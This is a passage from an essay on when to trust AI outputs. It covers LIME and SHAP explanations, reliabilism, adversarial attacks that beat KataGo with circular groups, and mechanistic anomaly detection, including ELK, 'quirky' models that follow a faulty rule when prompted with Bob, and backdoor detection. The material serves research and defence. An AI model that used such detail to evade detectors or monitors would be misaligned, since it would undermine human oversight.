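For "not bad", the starting point is 0.5. If "not" is added first, it lowers the output by 0.1, and "bad" then raises it by 0.5. If "bad" is added first, it lowers the output by 0.4, and "not" then raises it by 0.8. Averaged over the two orders, "not" contributes +0.35 and "bad" contributes +0.05. These add up to 0.40, the difference between the starting point and the classifier's output of 0.9.

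Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores and the starting value must sum to the model's output. An absent feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score must not fall. LIME's scores for "not bad" fail the first condition because, with the starting value, they sum to 0.8 rather than the model's output.

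LIME and Shapley values are closely related. If the full text and the empty text get infinite weight in LIME's regression, and the other two copies get equal weight, the coefficients become the Shapley values, 0.35 and 0.05. But in a test on a decision tree with ten features, Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's own weights reversed the direction of some effects compared with the Shapley weights. A user could therefore be told that a feature counted for a prediction or against it, depending on the method.

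Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of features, so in practice SHAP estimates them. It also has to give each missing feature some value, and usually averages over the values that the feature takes in the data. The proof shows how to divide credit for an output if people accept the three conditions, but none of the conditions concerns whether the output is correct.

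### Newsgroup posts, wolves and huskies

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME with simulated users, on classifiers that sorted book and DVD reviews into positive and negative. They labeled a random 25% of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated users saw only the explanation, and rejected a prediction if the explanation's linear model gave a different answer without the untrustworthy features. On a scale where 100 means accepting all the trustworthy predictions and no others, users scored between 92 and 97 with LIME, between 82 and 94 with a method based on gradients, and about 14 with randomly chosen features.

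LIME was good at identifying predictions that depended on particular words. But the scoring did not use the reviews' true labels, so a wrong prediction counted as trustworthy if it depended on acceptable words. The simulated users also knew in advance which words were unacceptable.

The next experiment did compare the users' choices with real performance. The researchers trained a classifier to tell posts in a newsgroup about Christianity from posts in one about atheism. It got 94.0% of the posts kept back from training right. A second version, trained after they removed many words that would not carry over to other texts, got only 88.6%. They then tested both on 819 new web pages about each subject. The original classifier got 57.3% right, and the cleaned one got 69.0%.

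LIME showed that the original classifier used words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header and has nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* reports a similar pattern in the held-out posts, where the word appeared in almost 20% of posts but only twice in those about Christianity. Using the word therefore raised the classifier's score on the held-out posts.

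Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw explanations from both classifiers for six posts, with at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The researchers tested each way of producing and selecting the explanations on 100 people. Participants were good at finding the better classifier in every version, and they did better with LIME than with a simpler method that deletes words until the prediction changes. Someone who went by the held-out scores would have chosen the worse classifier.

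This is good evidence that explanations can reveal a fault that an ordinary test misses. It is weaker evidence for relying on the winner, which still got 31% of the web pages wrong on a task where guessing would get half wrong. Explanations also helped people improve the original classifier. Over three rounds, which took about eleven minutes in total, participants read explanations and marked words for removal. The retrained classifiers did better on web pages the participants had never seen.

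In their best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the explanations:

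| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, though a second look at the photographs might have helped a little, and the study had no comparison group that looked twice without explanations. More importantly, every student judged a bad classifier, so the results would look the same if explanations made people more suspicious of all classifiers, including good ones.

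### Irrelevant reasons and relevant ones

An explanation showing that the model based its answer "wolf" on snow gives the user grounds for doubt, because the answer can be trusted only where snow and wolves go together. The answer may still be right, and the model labeled most of the students' ten photographs correctly, but the explanation removes the reason for relying on it.

A relevant reason gives weaker grounds for trust. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on Google's Inception network, which had labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They say this explanation increases trust in the classifier despite the wrong answer, because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. That may be right about the classifier, but a user who accepted the answer because of the fretboard would have been mistaken, since both kinds of guitar have one.

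A faulty rule can use the same features as a sound one and give them the same weight, which is why making small changes to the digits of 27 + 45 could not distinguish the two adders.

Seeing an irrelevant reason for an answer can lower a user's confidence in it much more than seeing a relevant reason raises it. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 inputs, and explanations show an irrelevant reason for 40 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. Answers with irrelevant reasons are then right 40% of the time, which is 40 percentage points below the overall rate. Of the 900 answers with relevant reasons, 760 are right, or about 84%, which is four points above the overall rate.

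The imbalance arises because most of the wrong answers in this example also have sensible-looking reasons. If 190 of the 200 wrong answers had irrelevant reasons, a relevant reason would raise the chance of a right answer to almost 99%. The value of a relevant reason therefore depends on how often a model's wrong answers also have relevant reasons, which the LIME experiments did not measure.

Users can get more from an explanation by looking at the direction of each score. Asthma is plainly relevant to pneumonia, but a doctor who saw that it *lowered* a patient's predicted risk would have grounds to object. Users may also reject good answers because the model has found a real pattern that looks irrelevant to them. All these judgments assume that the explanation is faithful, and Brundage and colleagues warn that clear but misleading explanations could lead to "unjustified trust".

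### Explaining the novel input itself

LIME needs no previous study of the model, so a user can apply it to a novel input immediately. Someone who relies on knowledge of the learned algorithm must first show that the new input belongs to the domain they studied, but a LIME user can skip this step because the explanation is about that input. Speed is rarely an obstacle. In 2016, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, although it took about ten minutes to explain one by the image classifier Inception.

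LIME also provides information that more test cases might not. If every available photograph of a wolf has snow in it, a thousand correct answers can't show whether the animal or the snow matters, but greying out the snow can. The result is still a list of influences on one output, though, and it gives stronger grounds for doubt than for trust, whether the input is novel or familiar.

An explanation of one input would save effort if it also applied to others, but in *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's users can't tell when it does. Someone who learned from "not bad" that "not" adds 0.5 toward a positive prediction might expect it to do the same in "not good".

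Their solution is a rule that states where it applies. An *anchor* is a set of conditions, true of the input, under which the model almost always gives the same output. If A is the rule and z is an altered input that satisfies it, then A is an anchor for x when

P(f(z) = f(x)) ≥ τ.

The researchers set the precision threshold τ to 0.95. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is that the words "not" and "bad" both appear. If either is missing, the user knows the rule doesn't apply.

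"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" tested anchors on models that predicted income, re-arrest and loan repayment. Simulated users who applied one LIME explanation to every new case predicted the model's output correctly 66–81% of the time. Users given one anchor were right at least 93% of the time, but they could make predictions for only 1–29% of cases. A study with 26 students also found that anchors usually led to more accurate predictions.

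These figures measure whether people can predict the model's output, not whether that output is right. For the adder that never carries, "the tens digits are 2 and 4" is a perfect anchor for an answer in the sixties. The adder gives such an answer for all 100 choices of units digits, and 45 of those answers are wrong.

An anchor can still give excellent grounds for doubting a system. One system correctly answered "dog" when asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", but the anchor for that answer was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when the researchers asked what toenail was paired in the flowchart.

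Anchors are least helpful in borderline cases. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. The anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country, so it would apply to few other people.

### Building a picture from many explanations

The other way to reach novel inputs is to collect explanations until they add up to a picture of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method for this in the LIME paper, which they call SP-LIME. It explains a large set of inputs and gives each feature an importance

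Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ|),

where wᵢⱼ is the score of feature j in the explanation of input i. It then selects a few inputs whose explanations together include as much of the total importance as possible. It adds one input at a time, always the one that contributes most that is new, and this simple procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. With the same aim, the researchers later selected sets of anchors. A single anchor for a model of re-arrest covered 4.8% of test cases on average, but they report coverage of around half from ten well-chosen explanations.

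Such collections can lead to discoveries. Lundberg and Lee lined up many explanations from a model that predicted income from census data, and saw that marital status had the strongest influence. They inferred that many people had reported their joint income as a couple instead of their own.

Software for SHAP usually condenses the collection further, into one average score per feature. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers who used interpretability tools, and all ten used these averages in their work. In an income model the researchers examined, capital gains had the third-highest average score, 0.73, compared with 0.43 for hours worked. But capital gains were among the three strongest influences for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. Their average was high because they had a very large effect on the predictions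 for a few people, though they had little effect for the rest. When seven of the developers saw four different rankings instead of one, they became less sure that they understood the model.

All these collections of explained cases are still samples, so they can miss rare behavior. If a model handles one input in 1,000 by some unusual route, 100 randomly chosen explanations have about a 10% chance of including such a case. SP-LIME may do no better, because it gives low importance to a feature that matters only in rare cases. Each explanation also examines altered copies of the input, which gives more information than a list of test results, but the copies may all miss the same fault.

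These explanations would miss the fault in the adder. If deleting a digit means setting it to 0, the digits of 24 + 45 get scores of 20, 4, 40 and 5 whether the adder is faulty or correct, and the linear fit is perfect for both. Setting digits to 0 can never create a carry, so the same would happen for every sum without one. An engineer could collect an explanation for each of these sums and still conclude that the machine does ordinary addition.

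Supporters of per-input explanation can reply that the user should get an explanation of the model's answer to 27 + 45 when that sum comes up, since changing its 7 to 0 does expose the fault. An explanation of a new input is therefore better evidence than a picture of the model built from explanations of earlier inputs. But someone has to read each explanation, and anyone who knows enough to spot the fault in a two-digit sum could do the addition almost as quickly.

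## The case for relying on tested performance instead

Few people who rely on a pocket calculator know how it works, and hardly anyone wants an explanation of each answer. Similarly, Durán and Jongsma (2021) observe in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that physicians already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose inner workings they can't fully explain.

Lipton points out that if trusting a model just means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. Lipton doesn't claim that this is all people mean by trust. Someone might trust a model to forecast crime accurately without trusting it to allow for racial bias in its training data. But for a user who only wants to know whether an output is right, the argument challenges both understanding the model's algorithm and explaining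 the output as grounds for relying on it.

### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied it to computer simulations as *computational reliabilism*, and Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program gives trustworthy results most of the time, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose it recommends is right, even if nobody can explain how it calculated that dose.

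Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a program is reliable. Developers can compare its outputs with known solutions and experimental data. They can also run a robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how the model was built. The other two sources are the past successes and failures of the methods used, and expert judgement.

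Durán and Jongsma argue that looking inside a program can't replace evidence of tested performance. Suppose program A classifies skin cancers, and a second program, P, reports that A based its answer on the size and colour of a mole. Unless someone shows that P describes A correctly, the user is just relying on a second opaque program. This objection is strong against feature attributions, since LIME and Shapley values can disagree about the same output, but weaker against compact proofs, because anyone can check their mathematics.

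Durán and Jongsma also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, and they leave open how the two would work together. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that their critics' main worry was whether computational reliabilism is a good alternative to transparency.

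On this view, a reliable program must not only score well on tests but also fit the relevant scientific knowledge and stand up to debate and replication. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not a fluke of training. Durán argues that the score still gives no reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, not facial features.

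This makes the view more plausible, but experts can't always apply the extra requirement just by knowing what input a model receives. They could reject the face classifier because they knew it received only faces. But the classifier that told wolves from huskies received photographs of the animals, which are reasonable input. To reject it, experts had to discover that it relied on snow, either from an explanation or by testing it on photographs of wolves without snow.

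### From a justified belief to an action

Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief in an output is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable program detects a raised risk of blood poisoning in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could believe the program and want to keep the baby safe.

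Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that even consistent accuracy and a clear explanation together are not enough for trust. Trust involves deciding to accept an output and act on it, and that decision also depends on a person's goals, resources and attitude to risk. Páez concludes that there is "no simple correlation between explanation and trust". By the same argument, test results don't guarantee trust either.

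Páez leaves open whether decision theory can analyse trust properly, but a simple calculation shows why the stakes matter. Let p be the probability that an output is right, G the benefit of acting on a right output and L the harm from acting on a wrong one. Acting is better than doing nothing, on average, when

p · G > (1 − p) · L.

If relying on a wrong output does 19 times as much harm as relying on a right one does good, the output must be more than 95% likely to be right to be worth relying on. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, it must be more than 99% likely to be right. An output that is 97% likely to be right is therefore good enough in the first case but not in the second. These thresholds apply to the probability for the particular input, but a test gives only an average over the inputs tested.

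### When a test score applies to a new case

Durán describes reliability as a propensity, not merely a track record. A reliable program would usually give right outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet. That range may be narrow. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

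A model's overall error rate depends on the mix of cases it meets:

overall error = Σ qₖ · eₖ,

where qₖ is the share of cases of type k and eₖ is the model's error rate on that type. Suppose a game-playing program loses 97% of games in which some unusual pattern appears and wins all the others. If the pattern appears in one game in 10,000, the program loses about one game in 10,300, and a test of 1,000 games has a 90% chance of not including the pattern at all. But an opponent who can produce the pattern every time will beat the program in 97% of games, although the program hasn't changed.

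Tested performance justifies reliance only if the new inputs resemble the tested ones in kind and each kind occurs about as often as it did in testing. It isn't obvious that this condition could fail badly for a program that plays Go, because the rules never change, every game has an opponent trying to win, and the program can practise against itself millions of times.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

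In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties.

KataGo, a free Go program published in 2019, plays far better than any human. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a search then uses the network to explore possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run its network on any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

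Their first attacker won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a hand-written rule about passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected version, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo, and it discovered a much more serious weakness. It also beat KataGo without the protection:

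| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 steps per move. More search helps it resist their attack, but ten million steps take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. They tested that setting in only 50 games, so KataGo's true loss rate against the attack could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, which is still terrible for a program this strong.

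The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large group that forms a loop, then slowly surrounding and capturing it. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved its group at any time before move 189. They thought even someone with only a few months' experience might have found the necessary moves. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so it gave users no useful warning.

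The attacker is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it. After more than 2,300 games, a public Go server ranked it at around 17 kyu, a novice's level. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

Lipton argues that people can expect to lose nothing by handing control to a model if it tends to make mistakes only where people do too. If it fails on cases that people get right, human supervision may still be worthwhile. The Go program KataGo fails in this second way, since a casual player supervising it could have prevented some of its defeats.

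The discovery is a success for testing, because Wang and colleagues found the weakness by searching for behaviour that beat KataGo, without knowing what algorithm its network had learned. The result is also easy to use, since anyone can now distrust KataGo's estimates when there is a circular group on the board. But many enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Circular groups are very uncommon in normal play, so people had learned little about them from years of ordinary games.

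A reliabilist can reply that proper testing includes deliberate attacks and that KataGo hadn't had enough testing of this kind. That is fair, but users still can't tell from this when testing is sufficient. An attack may fail because the weakness is absent or because the attacker didn't train for long enough.

It is also unclear which range of cases should count when someone judges a single output, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem for reliabilism. For example, KataGo can estimate that it has a 99% chance of winning just before it loses a circular group. The process behind that estimate is very reliable across Go positions in general but very unreliable when a circular group is under attack. Before 2022, users looking at KataGo's record had little reason to treat circular groups as a separate category.

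### Two or three channels at layer 26

After finding the attack, Wang and colleagues looked inside the network for its cause. They compared pairs of positions that were identical except for one or two stones, which completed the circle in one position and broke it in the other. These stones hardly affected the score or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

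Each layer of the network has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the circular and the broken version. The same channels also differed between the original network and one retrained on circular groups, but showed nothing unusual in a control pair where the circle was broken in both positions. The researchers warn that these channels may not be the root cause, because the original and retrained networks already differed noticeably at around layer 21.

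KataGo's creator, David Wu, has suggested why KataGo overestimates the safety of circular groups. It may count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. The total would stop at the end of a straight line of stones, but in a ring it could go round again, so after three laps a group with two liberties would appear to have six. This explanation is still a hypothesis.

The finding is far from showing which positions KataGo judges correctly. To infer that KataGo is right about an untested position, a user needs a recognisable class of positions, evidence that KataGo uses a known algorithm for all of them, and proof that the algorithm is correct for that class. Researchers would first have to change the activity in these channels and see whether KataGo's judgement improved. So far they have compared activity and suggested such interventions as a possible next step.

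They would also have to distinguish the circular groups KataGo misjudges from those it judges correctly. The channels also responded, though more faintly, to a safe circular group, so an alarm based on them might go off when KataGo was right. Setting the alarm's threshold would require tests on groups of many shapes and sizes. The alarm would also have to cover the search, because a board with no circular group may lead to one several moves later.

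Even a perfect detector of circular groups would not show that KataGo plays well in all other positions. Wang and colleagues built a board by hand on which Black can always win by following a simple rule, yet KataGo lost as Black 40% of the time when playing against itself. Nobody knows perfect play in Go, so researchers can't check whether all of KataGo's moves are correct. They might do better with a narrower claim, for example that KataGo correctly judges whether certain kinds of group can escape capture. Proving even this would require much more knowledge of the algorithm, and the online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* presumes that the network is far too large for existing methods to reveal that algorithm.

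### Retraining against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of its practice games from positions with circular groups. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search and none of 400 against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 steps of search.

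Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. In every case, a newly trained attacker could still win with a circular group. The table also includes one result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

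| Program | Search steps per move | Won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show whether KataGo was getting better or worse. Tseng and colleagues say the defences made attacks harder. For example, one attacker beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 steps but in only 4% at 4,096. They also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version, which sometimes gave away two stones for no reason and so lost a decisive fight. An attacker exploiting this won 91% of games at 512 steps.

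*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raises two possibilities. KataGo may have one or two bugs that retraining can remove, or there may always be another exploit, however many its developers fix. The 2024 results are closer to the second, although most of the reliable attacks were variations on the circular group. People see these variations as much the same problem and can easily learn to defend against all of them. KataGo learned to handle the examples in its training but not the general idea. Testing only on known attacks would therefore have made each retrained version look much safer than it was.

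The vision transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have its mistaken assumptions challenged. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program. As of October 2026, no published test seems to show a later version of KataGo withstanding a newly trained attacker.

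Researchers still rely on KataGo for ordinary positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses its predictions of who will control each point to measure the tension in a game. The pattern of tension stayed very stable when the researchers varied the search from 20 to 200 steps. This is a robustness analysis of the kind Durán and Formanek recommend, and it supports using the measure on games like those tested, which KataGo had played against itself. This analysis could not have exposed the problem with circular groups, because they are rare in such games and KataGo can misjudge them even after ten million steps.

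## The case for combining the two: checking that a new input uses a known mechanism

An alarm that went off whenever the network processed a position in an unfamiliar way might have helped KataGo's users. Proponents of combining the two approaches propose alarms of this kind. Researchers first establish how a model works on a *trusted set* of inputs, where it is known to behave normally. For each new input, they then check whether the model produced its output in the same way. A user can rely on outputs that pass, and someone reviews the rest.

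This approach, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, combines the first position's focus on mechanisms with the second's focus on individual outputs. It requires less human work than either, because a computer makes the comparison and nobody has to understand the mechanism or read an explanation.

### A diamond in a vault

Paul Christiano set out the idea in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its output may be misleading.

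In a thought experiment, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault, but the model only predicts pictures. It predicts the same picture if the diamond stays, if a thief replaces it with a good fake, or if a thief tampers with the cameras. Comparing the predictions with the footage can't distinguish these cases, because the predictions are accurate in all three.

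Christiano's proposal starts with situations in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. Researchers look for an explanation, π, of why the model predicts an unchanging diamond in those situations. For example, the model may represent the cameras as picking up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the model makes a new prediction that the diamond is safe, the researchers test whether π explains that prediction too. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the arrangement of atoms changes even though the picture stays the same, so π no longer applies.

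Let f(x) be a number describing the model's output for input x, and let E[f] be its average over a trusted set of inputs. For a new input x*, the task is to find how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation within the trusted set. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs, but here an input is anomalous only if the model handles it in a new way, however ordinary or strange the input itself is.

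ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" in 2022 and expected finding explanations automatically to be hard. It encouraged other researchers to try practical methods on models known to contain two different mechanisms. Most experiments since then have done this, using statistics of a model's internal activity in place of an explanation.

### From a trusted set to an alarm

A typical detector takes four steps:

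1. Researchers collect a trusted set. Correct answers are not quite enough, because a model can reach a correct answer in an abnormal way. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, acknowledge that their method needs examples whose underlying mechanisms people trust, and that these may be hard to obtain.
2. They run the model on the trusted set and record some internal features, such as the activations at one layer or the outputs of probes.
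3. They record the same features for a new input and compute an anomaly score, which measures how far the features are from those of the trusted set.
4. They flag the input if its score is above a chosen threshold.

A common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where x is now the list of features for the new input and μ is the average list over the trusted set. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies on the trusted set and how the features vary together. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, makes a deviation count for less in directions where trusted inputs often vary.

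Suppose a detector records two features. On the trusted set, each has an average of 5 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they are usually high together or low together. If a new input's features deviate from the averages by a and b, the formula becomes

d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

| Input | Features | Deviations a and b | d² | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 and 7 | +2 and +2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
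| Second | 7 and 3 | +2 and −2 | 40 | 6.3 |

Both inputs are equally far from the average in a straight line. The second gets a distance three times as large because it combines a high value with a low one, which trusted inputs rarely do. If the trusted features follow a bell-shaped distribution, 5% of trusted inputs have a distance above 2.45. A threshold at that distance would pass the first input and flag the second.

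Keenan and colleagues suggest, among other methods, choosing a threshold by fixing the share of trusted inputs it would flag. Suppose one input in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector flags 90% of anomalous inputs and 5% of normal ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs would be anomalous. But only about one in 9,500 of the inputs that pass would be anomalous, so a pass would be useful if someone could check the roughly 5% that are flagged.

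To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models with two known mechanisms. They further trained eight language models on each of twelve tasks separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob's rule is to say yes if the city lies east of Greenwich, which gives the right answer for Tokyo but the wrong one for Sydney and New York. In Bob's version of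 addition, the first digit of the sum is one too high, so 12 + 14 = 36.

The researchers used the easiest quarter of Alice's questions as the trusted set. The detector's features were the outputs of probes trained at every layer to tell true statements from false ones, and its score was the Mahalanobis distance. (They separately used such probes to read the correct answer from a model's activations.) They then tested whether the detector could distinguish the hardest quarter of Bob's questions from the hardest quarter of Alice's.

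With one standard type of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.94 over eleven tasks. It was above 0.99 for seven of them, including hemispheres, review sentiment and most of the arithmetic. It was lowest, between 0.78 and 0.85, for questions about capitals, science and book authors. On these three, the models had not learned to behave very differently for the two names.

These results overstate how well detection works, because every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and a detector could have scored well just by responding to an unfamiliar name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector.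 On Mistral 7B, this change improved detection only on modular addition and often made it much worse on the other tasks.

Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scores on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. As in 2023, the trusted questions were easy and the test questions hard. These are the average AUROCs across detectors:

| Task | Bob's rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
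| Five kinds of arithmetic | A systematic error, such as a wrong first digit in addition | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| Does the city have over 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? | 0.80 | 0.52 (no separate behaviour learned) |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a negative word? | 0.74 | 0.53 (no separate behaviour learned) |
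| Is this answer to a science question right? | Does it appear in the accompanying text? | 0.52 | 0.42 (no separate behaviour learned) |
| Is the review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 0.49 | 0.53 |

We can learn little from three of Llama's low scores, because the model had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, leaving nothing to detect. But it had learned to do so for population and sentiment, and the detectors still did no better than guessing on average. The science questions had a separate problem. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, a far larger shift than the researchers intended.

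The averages include some poor detectors. The best detector for each task reached at least 0.97 on all the arithmetic, but only 0.76 for sentiment on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Picking the best detector also requires examples already labelled as anomalous, which a user worried about unknown anomalies doesn't have. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that high-stakes uses will probably need better methods.

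They also scored the detectors separately on questions where Alice and Bob agree because Bob's faulty rule happens to give the right answer. With the Mahalanobis distance on activations, the AUROC for Mistral was 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on those where Bob's answer is wrong. For Llama, the figures were 0.75 and 0.71. So the detectors identified Bob's way of answering at least as well when it led to a right answer as when it led to a wrong one. A mechanism detector should do this, but it means that an alarm is evidence of an error only if the unusual mechanism tends to be wrong.

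Changing the detector made less difference than one might expect. Across tasks and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for a score based on the nearest trusted examples, and at 0.99 with those for a count of newly active features in a sparse autoencoder. Other detectors estimated how much each attention head affected the answer, which is closer to studying a mechanism. Their results were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of feature brought no improvement. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an EleutherAI report on the same project, also found that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat those that use only activations. Scoring whole batches of inputs worked better than scoring them one at a time, but that is little help to someone deciding whether to rely on a single output.

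### Changing the weights slightly

Keenan and colleagues (2026) instead compare a new input with the trusted set using influence functions, a tool from statistics that is usually used to estimate how a training example affected a model's behaviour. If two inputs rely on the same weights, a small change to those weights should affect the model's performance on both, and influence functions measure this shared dependence.

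The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model. Each copy's weights differ a little from the originals, but a penalty keeps them close, and the procedure favours copies that still do well on trusted examples. For each copy w, it records the *loss* ℓ on every input, which is high if the copy gives a low probability to the original model's answer. Using the original model's own answer means that nobody needs to know the right one. The score of a new input x is

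score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)],

where the correlation is taken over the altered copies. A *low* score marks an anomaly.

In the following made-up example, a model labels three photographs "aeroplane". The first is a trusted photograph of an aeroplane. The second is a new photograph of one. The third shows something else, but contains a small checkerboard pattern that the model has learned to label "aeroplane":

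| Photograph | Loss in copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Checkerboard | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The losses for the two aeroplanes rise and fall together, which suggests that the model uses the same mechanism to recognise both. The loss for the checkerboard photograph varies independently of them.

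A learned response like the one to the checkerboard is a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that gives a fixed result whenever a trigger is present. Keenan and colleagues explain why their method should find backdoors with the approximation

Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(x)] ≈ gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′,

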